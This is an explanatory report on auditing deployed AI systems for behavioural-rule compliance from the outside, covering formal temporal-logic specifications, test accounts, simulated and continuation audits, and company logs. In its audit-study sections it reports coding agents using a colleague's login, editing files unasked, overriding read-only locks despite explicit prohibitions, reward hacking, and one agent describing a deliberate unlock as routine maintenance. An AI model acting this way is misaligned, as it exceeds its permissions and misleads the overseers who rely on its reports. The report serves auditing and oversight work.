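# Auditing deployed AI systems for compliance with behavioural constraints without access to training internals

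## What an outside auditor can see, and what has to be tested

A behavioural audit is a structured check of whether an AI system follows a stated rule about its conduct. Regulators, customers, journalists and researchers all have reasons to run one, but most of them can only watch what the system does and cannot inspect how its developer made it. The rules are often ordinary. For example, a company may require its payment agent, a program that uses a language model to pay bills on its own, to get a human's approval before any transfer above $10,000. A companion chatbot, which people talk to for company, may have to remind a minor at least every three hours that it is not human.

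Both rules closely resemble published examples. *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026) gives a ban on transactions above $10,000 without human authorisation as an example of what a finance product might need. The Oregon Legislature's *Enrolled Senate Bill 1546* contains the three-hour reminder. The bill takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The Rest of the West*.

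### How a system comes to behave as it does

A deployed AI system is built around a language model, a very large mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training sets these numbers, so nobody writes the system's conduct line by line. Developers first train the model to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous collection of documents. The resulting model can continue almost any text, including one in which a clerk pays an invoice that nobody approved. Post-training then pushes the model towards the conduct its developer wants. Developers also increasingly look to post-training for improvements in capability, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*.

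A reward function shapes much of a system's behaviour during training. It is a rule, or sometimes a second trained model, that scores a run of the system. The developer has the system attempt many tasks, scores each attempt, and adjusts the weights so that high-scoring conduct becomes more likely. Details of the scoring can change which conduct training favours. Suppose the payment agent gets one point for each invoice it pays on the day it arrives, and human approval takes two days. Training will then favour paying large invoices at once, without waiting for approval. If the agent also loses five points for each unapproved transfer, waiting becomes the better policy. An auditor who could read the reward function would know a good deal about what the developer asked for, but not whether the system learned it, because the scores cover only the situations that came up in training.

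The company that deploys the trained model in a product then writes standing instructions for it, connects it to tools such as a bank's payment interface or an email account, and often adds filters that block certain inputs or outputs. Developers spread their safeguards across training, deployment and later monitoring, a strategy that the second key update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls defence-in-depth. The company running the product may have had no part in the training. Alamdari and colleagues point out that many firms adopting language models lack strong in-house expertise and use the model as a black box. The payment agent's owner may therefore know as little about the reward function as the auditor does.

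An auditor therefore needs to test the product. The same model can comply with the $10,000 rule at one company, where the bank's interface rejects any large transfer that lacks an approval code, and break it at another, where the interface accepts everything. An outsider usually cannot tell which part of the product blocked a transfer. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) observe in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that someone who sees only inputs and outputs cannot study a filter separately from the model behind it. This seriously hinders anyone who wants to repair the system, but matters less to an auditor who only has to determine whether money left the account without approval.

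### Why the training records stay closed

Developers of commercial systems rarely show outsiders the training internals, which are the reward function, training data, training code and records of training runs. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) sets out the considerations that limit access. Access could expose trade secrets, since a competitor could copy a training method from its description. Data can also contain personal information, which European regulators may handle only as far as is necessary and proportionate for their task. Opening up a system also creates security risks, and auditors have limited money and expertise, so a full training pipeline might be more than they could use.

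The security argument has some merit. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, accept that many safety-relevant details are legitimately confidential, and note that developers already withhold some because criminals could use them to get around safeguards. But companies also benefit from light scrutiny. Casper and colleagues say that Google, while lobbying over the draft EU AI Act in 2021, made the unsubstantiated claim to legislators that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than direct access to source code, such as input/output auditing.

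Even an auditor with full legal powers may find that some of the records they want never existed in usable form. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025) write in *Can AI be Auditable?* that developers often regard documentation of data and testing as time-consuming and optional.

### Trajectories and constraints

An outsider can hope to obtain a trajectory, the ordered record of one run or session, with its inputs, outputs, tool calls and their times. In the benchmark *HINTBench* (2026), which uses a common format, each trajectory is a numbered list of messages. Message zero holds the task description and tool definitions. After that come the user's instructions, the agent's own messages (each with a "thought" and an action, which consists of a tool name and its arguments) and the results the tools return. A trajectory of the payment agent might contain a request to pay a $14,000 invoice, a call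 to the tool that asks a manager for approval, the manager's answer, a call to the transfer tool and the bank's confirmation.

Records differ in what they leave out. Many recent systems generate intermediate steps before giving a final answer, a technique the *International AI Safety Report 2026* credits with significant gains in capability, but an outside user may see none of those steps. In *Write Once, Check Many*, Nagarajan, Panesar and colleagues (2026) studied compliance checking using trajectories from which they had removed hidden reasoning and system prompts, leaving the user's messages, the tool calls and the results. These trajectories were still long. The median was 27,800 tokens (word fragments) in a collection of agents doing tasks that sometimes included a covert harmful one, and 3,600 in a collection of airline and retail customer-service sessions. Timestamps are also easy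 to lose, and without them an auditor cannot check compliance with a rule that requires a three-hour reminder.

Alamdari and colleagues give the outsider's view a compact mathematical form. At step t the system M receives an input iₜ and produces an output

oₜ = M(i₁, o₁, i₂, o₂, …, iₜ).

The output depends on the whole history so far, and the auditor sees the inputs i and outputs o but not M. An input may be empty, which covers an agent that keeps working after a single instruction.

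A behavioural constraint is a rule about what a system may, must or must not do, stated in terms of its observable conduct. "The agent should be careful with money" becomes a behavioural constraint only when someone specifies which conduct counts as careless. Motives don't matter, so an agent that asks for approval out of a trained habit and an agent whose tools force it to ask both comply. In the notation above, a constraint is a function that takes a trajectory and returns a value such as satisfied, violated or undecided. "Undecided" is needed because a session may still be running. For example, two hours into a conversation without a reminder, the chatbot has neither kept nor broken the three-hour rule.

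For some constraints, a single output is enough to show a violation. California's Adam's Law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), requires operators to take reasonable measures to prevent a companion chatbot from telling a child that it is human. If the underlying rule is simply "never claim to be human", an auditor who finds one such claim can establish a violation without reading the rest of the session.

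An auditor cannot check either of the two running examples from a single output. A $14,000 transfer looks the same on the bank's side whether or not a manager agreed to it, and only the earlier part of the trajectory shows whether one did. The chatbot broke its constraint by going three hours without showing a required message, so there is no offending message to find. Both constraints are trajectory-level, meaning that they depend on the order, timing or total of several steps.

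*Compositional Policy Violations* (Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) shows how checking each step separately can miss a violation. In its example, a purchasing agent may spend up to $100 at a time without approval and $250 a day in total. It makes three $90 purchases in one day. Each is under the $100 limit, but together they come to $270, which exceeds the daily limit. A more accurate check on each purchase would not help, because the violation depends on the day's total.

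A compliance check run at the end of a process may still need information from the earlier steps. Kurady and colleagues give an insurance example in which a policy requires a manager to see any account with more than $250,000 in past losses. A loss record of $210,000 arrives and passes. A later document adds $75,000, nobody repeats the check, and the system issues a quote automatically. Moving the check to the end would catch this case, but only because it would then use a total built up over the earlier steps, which makes it a check on the trajectory. When several quantities settle at different moments, no single position is late enough for all of them. The paper, which also proposes its own trajectory-level monitor, uses invented examples and so offers no evidence of how often such breaches happen, though the logical point does not depend on their frequency.

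### The ladder of access

Auditors use a ranked set of terms borrowed from software testing to describe how much of a system they can see. The descriptions below follow Casper and colleagues, who added the last category.

| Level of access | What the auditor gets |
|---|---|
| Black-box | The ability to give the system inputs and see its outputs |
| Output probabilities (a form of grey-box access) | In addition, how likely the model was to produce each possible next fragment of text |
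| Model internals (white-box) | The weights and the computations inside the model, and the ability to train it further |
| Documents and training records (outside-the-box) | Methods, code, training data, deployment details and the results of internal tests |

Documents and training records are somewhat separate from the other levels, since an auditor could receive a file of internal test results without any technical access to the model. Brundage and colleagues count training data as part of white-box access, but Casper and colleagues do not, so a reader can't tell from the phrase "white-box audit" alone whether anyone looked at the data. Logs, the stored records of trajectories from real use, are also hard to classify. They contain only inputs and outputs, yet the company usually holds them and has to agree, or be compelled, to hand them over.

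Most outside evaluations today are black-box, according to Brundage and colleagues. Cen and Alur consider black-box access the minimum any auditor should have, while Casper and colleagues argue that it is too little for a rigorous audit. These positions are closer than they sound, because Cen and Alur agree that auditors can't learn about a developer's intentions or working practices from black-box evidence. The access an auditor needs depends largely on whether they want to know what a system does or why it does it.

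### Audits, evaluations and monitoring

Brundage and colleagues use "evaluation" to mean any activity that measures the properties of an AI system or of the organisation behind it. An audit is a narrower activity in which a qualified party systematically examines evidence to assure others that a claim is accurate or that a system meets a standard. Companies routinely evaluate their own products with access that no outsider has, but they lack credibility. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on internal safety teams to narrow their scope or approve a product early so that it ships on schedule. Verma and colleagues report that outsiders place little trust in internal audits, partly because companies rarely publish the results.

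Cen and Alur distinguish between internal auditors, who work for the organisation, external auditors, whom it hires, and third-party auditors, such as regulators or journalists, whom it neither employs nor pays. Third-party auditors have the fewest conflicts of interest but often the poorest access. Brundage and colleagues want to end this trade-off by giving independent auditors deep access to non-public information. They consider assessments of public products alone valuable but insufficient, and their proposed audits cover a company's security, governance and safety decisions as well as its systems. An auditor can make real progress from the outside on the much narrower question of whether a payment agent waits for approval.

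Continuous monitoring means watching for changes that would undermine an earlier audit finding. These changes happen often, as when a developer updates the model or the company that runs the product rewrites its instructions or connects a new tool. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. An audit finding therefore needs a date, the product version and the test conditions. In its more technical sense, a "monitor" is a program that reads a trajectory step by step and reports whether a constraint is satisfied, violated or undecided. An auditor can run a monitor on last year's logs, and a company can run it on live sessions.

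### What an audit needs

To determine whether a system follows a rule, an auditor needs a testable statement of the rule, a set of trajectories, a verdict on each trajectory, and an inference from those verdicts to how the system behaves in general. A weakness in any of these makes the finding unreliable.

Oregon's rule is fairly easy to test because it states an interval. Eichen and Leong (2026) explain in *Adam's Law* that the law of that name repeals California's own three-hour reminder. The replacement requires only a notice "reinforced periodically", so someone has to choose an interval before any session can fail the test.

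Trajectories are useful only if the system reaches the point at which the rule applies. In *PROBE* (2026), which trains one model to audit another by talking to it, over 90% of the audited agent's tool calls were searches, so the rules about bookings, some of them among the most serious, went untested. Similarly, if an auditor never gets the payment agent to handle a large invoice, the records will show no violations of the rule on large invoices, but they won't be evidence that the agent follows it.

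Reaching a verdict can be mechanical, as when a script compares the amount of a transfer with $10,000. It is harder to decide whether a manager's "looks fine, go ahead once legal has seen it" was an approval. A labeller makes that decision. The labeller is the person, program or model that determines which relevant events occurred at each step.

The auditor is trying to infer the violation rate, which is the share of trajectories that break the constraint under stated conditions of use. An agent that skips approval in one session out of a hundred would still get through fifty independent sessions without a breach about 60% of the time. Cen and Alur propose treating the audit as a hypothesis test, with the legal presumption as the null hypothesis. Fifty clean sessions would then be enough for the company if the law presumes compliance, but far from enough if the law presumes non-compliance.

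## Turning a rule into a test on trajectories

Alamdari and colleagues word the payment rule as "Do not process a transaction above $10,000 without human authorization." A clerk would know how to follow this, but an auditor needs more detail, such as whether the authorisation has to come before the transfer and whether one authorisation can cover several transfers. Writing the rule in a formal language forces someone to answer these questions before testing starts.

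The auditor first chooses the events that matter and expresses each as a proposition, a statement that is either true or false at each step of a trajectory. The payment rule requires two propositions. *pay* is true when the agent transfers more than $10,000, and *ok* is true when a human authorises a payment. The labeller then marks where each proposition is true, which reduces a long record of messages and tool calls to a sequence such as "nothing, nothing, *ok*, *pay*".

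### Linear temporal logic

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a language for describing such sequences. Engineers have used it widely to specify how software and hardware should behave. It adds four operators to the ordinary "and" (∧), "or" (∨), "not" (¬) and "implies" (→).

| Operator | Written | True at a given step when |
|---|---|---|
| Next | ○p | p is true at the following step |
| Until | p U q | q is true now or at some later step, and p is true at every step before that |
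| Eventually | ◇p | p is true now or at some later step |
| Always | □p | p is true now and at every later step |

Only "next" and "until" are basic operators. ◇p is shorthand for "true U p", and □p is shorthand for ¬◇¬p, meaning that p never fails. A ban on claiming to be human becomes □¬*claims_human*.

An obvious first attempt at the payment rule is

¬*pay* U *ok*,

or "no large payment until a human authorises it". This is slightly wrong. As Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2026), in *The Infinite, in Finite Time*, point out, "until" is strong: p U q requires q to become true at some point. An agent that never received a large invoice would therefore break the rule, because nobody ever gave it an approval that it didn't need. The repair is to allow for the case in which no large payment ever happens:

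(¬*pay* U *ok*) ∨ □¬*pay*.

This version still has a hole, since one approval in January would license every large payment for the rest of the year. The auditor can close it by tying both propositions to a particular invoice k and making one copy of the formula for each invoice in the record:

(¬*pay*ₖ U *ok*ₖ) ∨ □¬*pay*ₖ.

The formula allows *ok*ₖ and *pay*ₖ to become true at the same step. That is correct if each step is an input followed by an output, because the manager's "yes" can be the input and the transfer the output. It would be a mistake if the labeller grouped everything that happened within a minute into one step, because the transfer might then have come before the "yes".

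The definition of *pay*ₖ also needs care because the English sentence allows more than one. If *pay*ₖ means "a single transfer above $10,000", the agent can pay a $14,000 invoice in two transfers of $7,000 without making the proposition true. If it means "the total paid on invoice k has passed $10,000", the second transfer makes it true.

### Three verdicts

LTL formulas describe runs that go on forever, but every record stops somewhere. Alamdari and colleagues deal with this by using a three-valued version of the logic. Given a record u and a rule φ, the verdict is

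- satisfied, if every possible continuation of u satisfies φ
- violated, if no possible continuation of u satisfies φ
- undecided, otherwise.

Once the manager approves the $14,000 invoice, the verdict is "satisfied", whatever the agent does next. If the transfer comes first, the verdict is "violated", and an approval the next morning won't change it. Bollig (2026) proves in *Runtime Verification*, a set of lecture notes on monitoring running systems, that both verdicts are always permanent. If the log stops while the invoice is still waiting for an answer, the verdict is "undecided".

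The company's full rule covers every invoice the agent will ever handle. Because there could always be another invoice, no record can justify the verdict "satisfied". A log with no violations supports only "not violated so far", so an auditor needs statistics to say anything about the agent's conduct in general.

Some researchers avoid the third verdict by treating each run as complete. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) assumes that every run ends in either success or failure. Amjad and colleagues argue against using completed traces for monitoring, because the system is still running after the observation ends. The better approach depends on the product. A chatbot session is over once the user closes it, but an invoice can stay open through dozens of the payment agent's sessions.

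### Which rules a record can refute

A safety property is a rule for which every violation shows up in some finite record. The term comes from software verification and does not refer to danger. The payment rule is a safety property because any breach happens at a particular transfer, and the record up to and including that transfer proves it.

A liveness property is a rule that no finite record can show has been broken, because some continuation would always satisfy it. Alamdari and colleagues give the example of a valid invoice that the agent must eventually pay. Payment months later would still comply, so an auditor can confirm compliance once the agent pays but can never establish a violation.

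The general rule for all invoices is harder still. Written as

□(*received* → ◇*paid*),

it has the same form as a standard example in Amjad and colleagues, in which every request must eventually get an acknowledgement. They show that no finite record gives a verdict on this formula. Whatever has happened so far, one possible future contains nothing but unanswered requests, which breaks the rule, and another contains nothing but acknowledgements, which keeps it. An auditor with ten years of logs would be no closer to a verdict than one with ten minutes.

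Adding a deadline solves the problem. "The agent must pay every valid invoice within 30 days" is a safety property, because once 30 days have passed without a payment, nothing the agent does later can undo the breach. But someone has to choose the deadline, and a payment on day 31 now violates the rule even though it complied with the original one.

Many rules mix the two kinds. Amjad and colleagues re-prove Alpern and Schneider's classic theorem that every rule of this sort combines a safety property with a liveness property. For example, the faulty first attempt at the payment rule, ¬*pay* U *ok*, combines "no large payment before an approval" with "an approval eventually comes". An auditor can use a record to refute the first property but not the second. An auditor who receives a mixed rule can test the safety part immediately and ask the rule's author for a deadline on the rest.

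### Why the reminder needs a clock

The companion chatbot's three-hour reminder already has a deadline, but LTL can't express it. The operators put steps in order without measuring the time between them, and twenty messages might take two minutes or a whole weekend. Bollig therefore describes timed records, in which each event carries a timestamp, and operators restricted to an interval of time. With these, the reminder rule becomes

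□(*on* → ◇≤3h (*reminder* ∨ *end*)).

Here *on* is true at every event of a continuing interaction with a known minor, up to its end. The formula requires either a reminder or the end of the interaction within three hours after each such event. The timed operator covers only later events, so a reminder can't count as the one that must follow it.

This is a safety property, even though the violation is an omission. Bollig's timed formulas apply only at recorded events, so the auditor discovers the breach when the next event is timestamped after the deadline. If the log stops after two hours and fifty minutes with no sign that the user left, the session is undecided, and counting it as a pass would overstate the company's compliance.

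### What the legal wording leaves open

Most of the difficulty in applying the formula is in deciding what *on* means. The California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), the statute whose reminder duty Adam's Law removes, requires a notification "at least every three hours for continuing companion chatbot interactions". It doesn't define "continuing", and law firms have paraphrased it differently. Skadden's *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting* (2025) uses "during ongoing interactions", while ZwillGen uses "after every three hours of continuous use", which could mean that only time spent chatting counts. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that it is unclear whether someone who leaves for a few minutes to use the restroom is still in the same interaction when they come back.

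Suppose a 14-year-old whose real birth date is on her account starts chatting at 16:00. She stops for dinner at 17:40, returns at 18:15, sees her first reminder at 19:20 and logs off at 20:00.

| How the auditor treats the dinner break | Deadline for the first reminder | Verdict on the session |
|---|---|---|
| The clock keeps running | 19:00 | Violated |
| The clock stops and then resumes | 19:35 | Satisfied |
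| A break of over 30 minutes starts a new interaction | 21:15 | Satisfied |

A company could abuse the last reading by treating any five-minute break as the end of an interaction. This could reset the clock so often that few children would ever see a reminder. A substitute bill from the Washington Legislature addressed this problem by requiring a notice at the start, every three hours during "continued interaction" and again whenever the user began a new session. A company would then gain nothing from a short threshold, because each reset would trigger another notice.

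It is also unclear when the clock starts. A California Assembly committee analysis of an earlier draft describes a notice at the beginning of any interaction and at least every three hours "thereafter". The enacted text separately requires that minors be told they are talking to an AI, but it doesn't specify when. The Iowa Legislature lets companies display a persistent visible disclaimer instead of periodic notices, which removes the need for a clock. That is a plain "always" rule, □*shown*, but an auditor would need a screen recording to check it because a message log may not include the disclaimer.

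The required interval between reminders varies by state and by the user's age. According to MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026), Connecticut and Washington require reminders every three hours for adults but every hour for minors, so the same session could pass in Oregon and fail in Washington.

The user's age can also determine whether a rule applies. California's reminder duty applies only when the operator "knows" that the user is a minor. Oregon's also applies when the operator has reason to believe it, and Washington's covers products directed to children. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* (2025) adds that what counts as knowing may depend on what information the operator collects and on other California laws about checking age. If a user registers as 19 and then mentions her eighth-grade maths test, Oregon's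 rule plausibly covers her, but California's might not. The conversation alone can't settle this, because the answer depends on what the company knew.

An outside auditor can't observe what an operator knows about a user's age, but can use an observable substitute, such as a test account with a 14-year-old's birth date. The auditor can also avoid the dispute about breaks by running a session without any. If that session lasts three and a half hours and no reminder appears, the system has violated the rule under all three readings in the table. An auditor can't control these conditions in logs of real use, so one who relies on logs should choose a reading in advance and report how many verdicts would change under the other two.

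### Totals, rates and comparisons

Some rules don't fit this logic even with a clock. One kind limits a running total. Alamdari and colleagues mention a ban on transactions that exceed an account's daily limit. If the agent pays amounts a₁, a₂, … during the day and the limit is B, the rule is

a₁ + a₂ + … + aₜ ≤ B at every step t.

LTL works with statements that are true or false and cannot add. The usual fix is to sum the payments in a counter outside the formula. The counter makes a proposition *over* true once the sum passes B, and the rule becomes □¬*over*. Kaptein and colleagues note that most rules of this sort can be checked by updating a few such values at each step, without rereading the whole record.

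The auditor needs every payment in the period, which may be spread over many sessions. From July 2027 Adam's Law, reproduced by GovBuddy, will require a default limit of two hours a day on a child's total time with all of an operator's companion chatbots. To check compliance, the auditor must combine the child's sessions across products. If the available sessions add up to two and a half hours in a day, the limit was exceeded whatever is missing, but a total of ninety minutes from an incomplete log doesn't show compliance.

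Other rules limit how often something may happen across many sessions, such as "the agent may skip approval for at most one in a thousand large payments". No single trajectory can break a rule like this. Kaptein and colleagues propose a similar limit for a company's whole fleet of agents, a "risk budget" on the expected number of tasks that end in a violation. To test a rate, an auditor needs either a complete log or a sample drawn by a known method, which supports only a statistical conclusion.

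A third kind of rule applies across sessions. A bank might require its loan assistant to offer the same terms to two applicants whose messages differ only in the name. Each session could look proper on its own, and the breach would appear only when the two were compared. Bollig calls properties that relate several runs hyperproperties, and researchers have built extensions of LTL for them. The auditor needs matched pairs of sessions, which real logs rarely contain, and so will usually have to create them. A single pair with different offers is weak evidence because, as Kaptein and colleagues stress, the same agent can act differently on two attempts at the same task. The auditor therefore has to repeat the pair many times and check whether the offers differ between the names by more than chance would explain.

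A rule can also involve two agents without new logic. In an example from Kaptein and colleagues, an information barrier separates a financial firm's advisory agent from its trading agent. The advisory agent reads confidential deal data and then delegates a task to the trading agent, but neither agent's own record shows a breach. If the auditor merges both records into one timeline, "no delegation to the trading side after reading deal data" is an ordinary safety property.

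### Whether formal rules miss the point

A critic could object that turning rules into tests strips them of their social meaning. Adam's Law requires reasonable measures against "excessive praise or flattery that is disproportionate to the context". An auditor can write this as □¬*excessive_praise*, but the formula is as vague as the phrase it contains. The Future of Privacy Forum makes a related complaint about Washington's law, which leaves "excessive praise" undefined and could catch many harmless conversations.

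Conduct can also satisfy a formula while defeating the purpose of the rule. Kaptein and colleagues worry that human reviewers with too much context to read and too little time will end up approving actions without scrutiny. If the payment agent's manager clicks "approve" two hundred times an hour, *ok* is true every time and the agent complies fully, even though nobody is overseeing the payments.

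The main reply is that vague rules can't be audited consistently. Alamdari and colleagues cite Lam and colleagues, who want audits to use explicit, verifiable criteria instead of loose judgements about whether a system is "fair" or "safe". Kaptein and colleagues insist that a rule always give the same result on the same record, since otherwise nobody could verify an audit by repeating it. The dinner-break session supports this view, because two careful auditors could reach opposite findings on it and the company would not know what to fix.

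This reply is convincing about consistency, but a repeatable test can still measure the wrong thing. The objection is strongest for rules about tone and relationships, where testing is almost entirely a matter of labelling, and much weaker for rules about order and timing. It still applies to the payment rule, but because the definition is formal, people can see what is wrong with it and change it. An auditor who suspects that managers approve invoices without looking at them can add a proposition for "the manager opened the invoice" and count an approval only if it came afterwards.

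## Collecting behaviour: test accounts, simulated sessions, logs and field observation

An auditor who has written a rule as a formula needs trajectories to check it against. Some auditors produce their own by using the product or by running simulated sessions with the underlying model. Others rely on logs of real use or observe the system in public. The method affects what a verdict can mean, because a breach that an auditor needed forty attempts to provoke is weak evidence of how the system behaves in ordinary use.

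### Test accounts

The most direct method is to use the product as a customer would. For example, an auditor might hold an unbroken three-and-a-half-hour chat from a test account with a child's birth date, and should record the screen with a clock visible. The auditor supplies the messages, and the recording shows how the complete product responds throughout the conversation, including any filters and timers the operator has built around the model. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) associates this kind of probing with outside researchers and civil-society groups.

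The main drawback is time. Fifty sessions of three and a half hours take 175 hours, although a script can run several accounts at once. Testing the payment agent also takes money and cooperation, because the auditor has to be a customer of the company that sells the agent, or recruit one, and a $14,000 test invoice leads to a real transfer. The auditor can play both the supplier and the manager, so that the agent pays an account the auditor controls and the auditor knows exactly when the manager approved the payment.

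Without an arrangement like this, a customer may see very little of the trajectory. For example, the agent might report "invoice paid" without showing any of the tool calls behind it. A new account also has no history, so an auditor can't use it to see how a chatbot treats someone who has talked to it every day for a year. The auditor's script determines which situations come up, so choosing those situations is a separate problem.

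### Simulated sessions

An auditor can work much faster by having a second language model play the user. The second model can also simulate any tool, such as a bank or email system, by writing the results the tool would have returned. A leading example is Petri, an open-source program that Anthropic launched in October 2025 and has used to assess every one of its Claude models since Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic later handed Petri to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that builds evaluation software, so that people would see its results as neutral. The current generation is Petri 3, and the latest release in Meridian Labs' version history is 3.0.9.

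Meridian Labs' *Petri Concepts* explains how an audit proceeds. Applied to the payment rule, it would go roughly like this:

1. A person writes a seed, a short description of the scenario. It might read: "You are a bookkeeper in a hurry. See whether the agent will pay a $14,000 invoice without approval."
2. The auditor model plans the scenario. It writes standing instructions for the target (the model under test), declares tools for requesting approval and transferring money, and sends the first user message.
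3. The target replies, perhaps with a call to the approval tool. No real code runs behind the tool.
4. The auditor model reads the reply and writes what happens next, such as "approval pending" or an impatient message from the bookkeeper.
5. The target and the auditor model keep taking turns until the auditor model ends the conversation or reaches a limit.
6. A judge model reads the transcript and scores it from 1 to 10 on a list of behaviours, citing particular messages as evidence.

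The auditor model can also roll the conversation back. If the target insists on approval, the auditor model can return to an earlier message and mention that the manager is on a long flight. Only the auditor model keeps the abandoned branch in its context. Rollback is useful for finding a violation, but it would distort an estimate of the violation rate, because a real bookkeeper can't rewind the agent and try a better excuse. Petri lets users switch rollback off.

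This process produces a full transcript with every tool call in order, so someone checking the payment rule can ignore the judge's scores and run the formula directly on the transcript. According to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, the default audit uses more than 170 seeds with up to 30 turns each and scores 38 behaviours. It takes a few hours and incurs "non-trivial" fees to model providers, which may also block accounts that send too many harmful requests.

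A standard simulated session tests a model with instructions and tools that the auditor model made up, rather than the whole product with the operator's filters or the bank's checks. If the chatbot's operator uses a software timer to display the three-hour reminder, the reminder won't appear in a simulation of the model alone, and the auditor could report a violation that no child would experience. The auditor could also miss a real violation, since a model may behave well under the auditor's instructions and badly under the operator's.

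Meridian Labs' *Petri Dish* describes an add-on that closes part of this gap for coding agents, which write and run software on a user's behalf. The add-on runs the target inside the real Claude Code, Codex CLI or Gemini CLI product, with the product's own instructions and tool definitions. The auditor model still simulates most of the tool results. There is no comparable built-in option for payment agents or companion chatbots.

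### How much the auditor's context changes the result

Petri's scores depend heavily on the material the auditor model is given beforehand. In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) ran Petri on coding tasks with two auditor models and two targets. In some audits they gave the auditor model a real codebase as inspiration, and in others they gave it transcripts of the target taking a related benchmark, along with the benchmark's abstract. The table shows the average scores for reward hacking, which here means using unintended workarounds to complete an impossible coding task. Higher scores are worse, and nearly every figure is an average over 20 audits.

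| Auditor model and target | No extra material | Codebase | Benchmark transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol auditing DeepSeek V4 Flash | 1.7 | 1.4 | 4.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol auditing Grok 4.5 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 6.1 |
| Grok 4.5 auditing DeepSeek V4 Flash | 3.9 | 1.8 | 7.0 |
| Grok 4.5 auditing Grok 4.5 | 4.8 | 1.3 | 9.1 |

Grok 4.5 is the target in two of these rows, and its scores range from 1.3 to 9.1. Even with no extra material, it scored 1.7 with one auditor model and 4.8 with the other. A reader who saw only one score could reasonably conclude that Grok 4.5 almost never cheats or that it nearly always does, depending on which score it was.

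The transcripts contributed less than the table suggests. Scores rose almost as much when Slater and colleagues supplied only the benchmark's abstract, so the gain seems to have come mainly from telling the auditor model what kind of trap to set. The increase also disappeared when they switched to another research group's reward-hacking scenarios, although a codebase still lowered scores in three of the four pairings. Neither resource had a consistent effect for the two other behaviours they tested, compliance with harmful instructions and sycophancy.

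It is unclear which score is closest to the truth. Slater and colleagues suggest that a codebase may restrict the auditor model's creativity, in which case the low scores would reflect a weaker test. They also suggest that targets may cheat less in realistic settings, which would make the low scores more representative of ordinary use. In the two pairings where scores fell most, the judges rated the scenarios as more realistic with a codebase, which fits the second explanation but doesn't rule out the first.

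A simulated audit is much better at showing that a violation can happen than at measuring how often it does. Slater and colleagues recommend trying several auditor models in a pilot. An auditor should also publish the seed, the models and the supporting material, because a score means little without them.

### Continuation audits

An auditor model that invents a workplace from scratch often produces an unconvincing one. Researchers at Anthropic measure realism by showing a judge model an audit transcript next to a real one and asking it to pick the real one. The realism win rate is how often the judge picks the audit transcript by mistake.

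A continuation audit begins with the record of a real session. Lim and Neo introduced the design in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (November 2026). They selected 100 sessions without known misconduct from SWE-Chat, a public collection of 5,851 sessions in which people worked with coding agents. A language model picked a natural place to cut each one. The target model received everything before the cut as its own history, and an auditor model then played the user and the tools for up to three more exchanges. A judge read the whole transcript but counted only misconduct after the cut.

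Lim and Neo tested three models in three situations, for a total of 900 audits. In one situation, the model's own login stopped working while a colleague's was in a nearby file. The models used the colleague's login in 1% to 6% of audits, depending on the model. In another, the user only asked questions, yet the models changed files in 6% to 31% of audits. In the last, the model needed to edit a read-only file, and it tried to get around the protection in 87% to 94% of audits.

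An agent might reasonably take a read-only file for a mistake and fix it. Lim and Neo therefore repeated the locked-file audits with project instructions that explicitly prohibited editing such files or changing their permissions. GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro stopped overriding the locks completely, but Moonshot's Kimi K3 still broke the rule in 13 of 100 audits. In one of them, it acknowledged the rule and then reasoned, "I'm told not to modify it, I need to work around it." These audits directly tested compliance with a behavioural constraint without information about how Moonshot trained the model.

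The continuations were also fairly convincing. In a subset of 90 audits, their realism win rate was 0.42, compared with 0.43 for the real sessions they continued and 0.29 for Petri audits that started from scratch. Those 90 audits came from only ten sessions, so the match needs confirming on a larger set. A scan for targets voicing suspicion of a test flagged 5 of the 900 audits and 1 of the 100 real sessions.

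Continuation should suit rules about running totals particularly well. For the purchasing agent with a $250 daily limit, an auditor could cut a real session at the point where the agent had spent $180 and see whether it then made a $90 purchase. A session that starts from nothing would first have to reach $180 in spending.

The method also has limits. Every session that Lim and Neo used came from Claude Code and none of the targets was a Claude model, so each target continued from a history that another model had written. A target may detect this and act differently. Some targets also never ran a command that would have revealed the colleague's login, so the rate of 1 to 6 per 100 understates how often targets would use a login they had found. The largest practical obstacle is getting real sessions. Programmers have made thousands of coding sessions public, but businesses are unlikely to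 publish their payment records, so an auditor of the payment agent would probably need the company's logs.

### Logs held by the company

Logs record what the system did with real users and real money, in greater volume than any test account can produce. Whether the company shares them voluntarily or because the law requires it, someone has to protect the personal information they contain. Vadlamani and colleagues describe log review as a typical task for regulators, who tend to have more access than other outsiders.

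A log made for fixing software faults may lack what an audit needs. The two running examples require at least the following.

| What the log must record | Why the auditor needs it |
|---|---|
| Every tool call, with its arguments and result | To see the amount of a transfer and whether it went through |
| The time of each event, including the start and end of a session | To put approval and payment in order and to measure three hours |
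| The version of the model, its instructions and its tools | To tie a violation to a particular product |
| Identifiers for the user and the invoice | To add up totals and follow one invoice through several sessions |
| Human decisions, such as the manager's reply | To establish whether anyone approved the payment |
| The user's age, as far as the company knew it | To decide whether the reminder rule applied |

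An agent's messages to the user can't substitute for a record of its tool calls. In one of Lim and Neo's audits, GPT-5.6 Terra found that someone had deliberately locked a file. It removed the lock and edited the file, describing each step as routine maintenance. It then worked on for about sixty messages without mentioning the unlocking again, so someone who read only the messages would have thought it was repairing a file.

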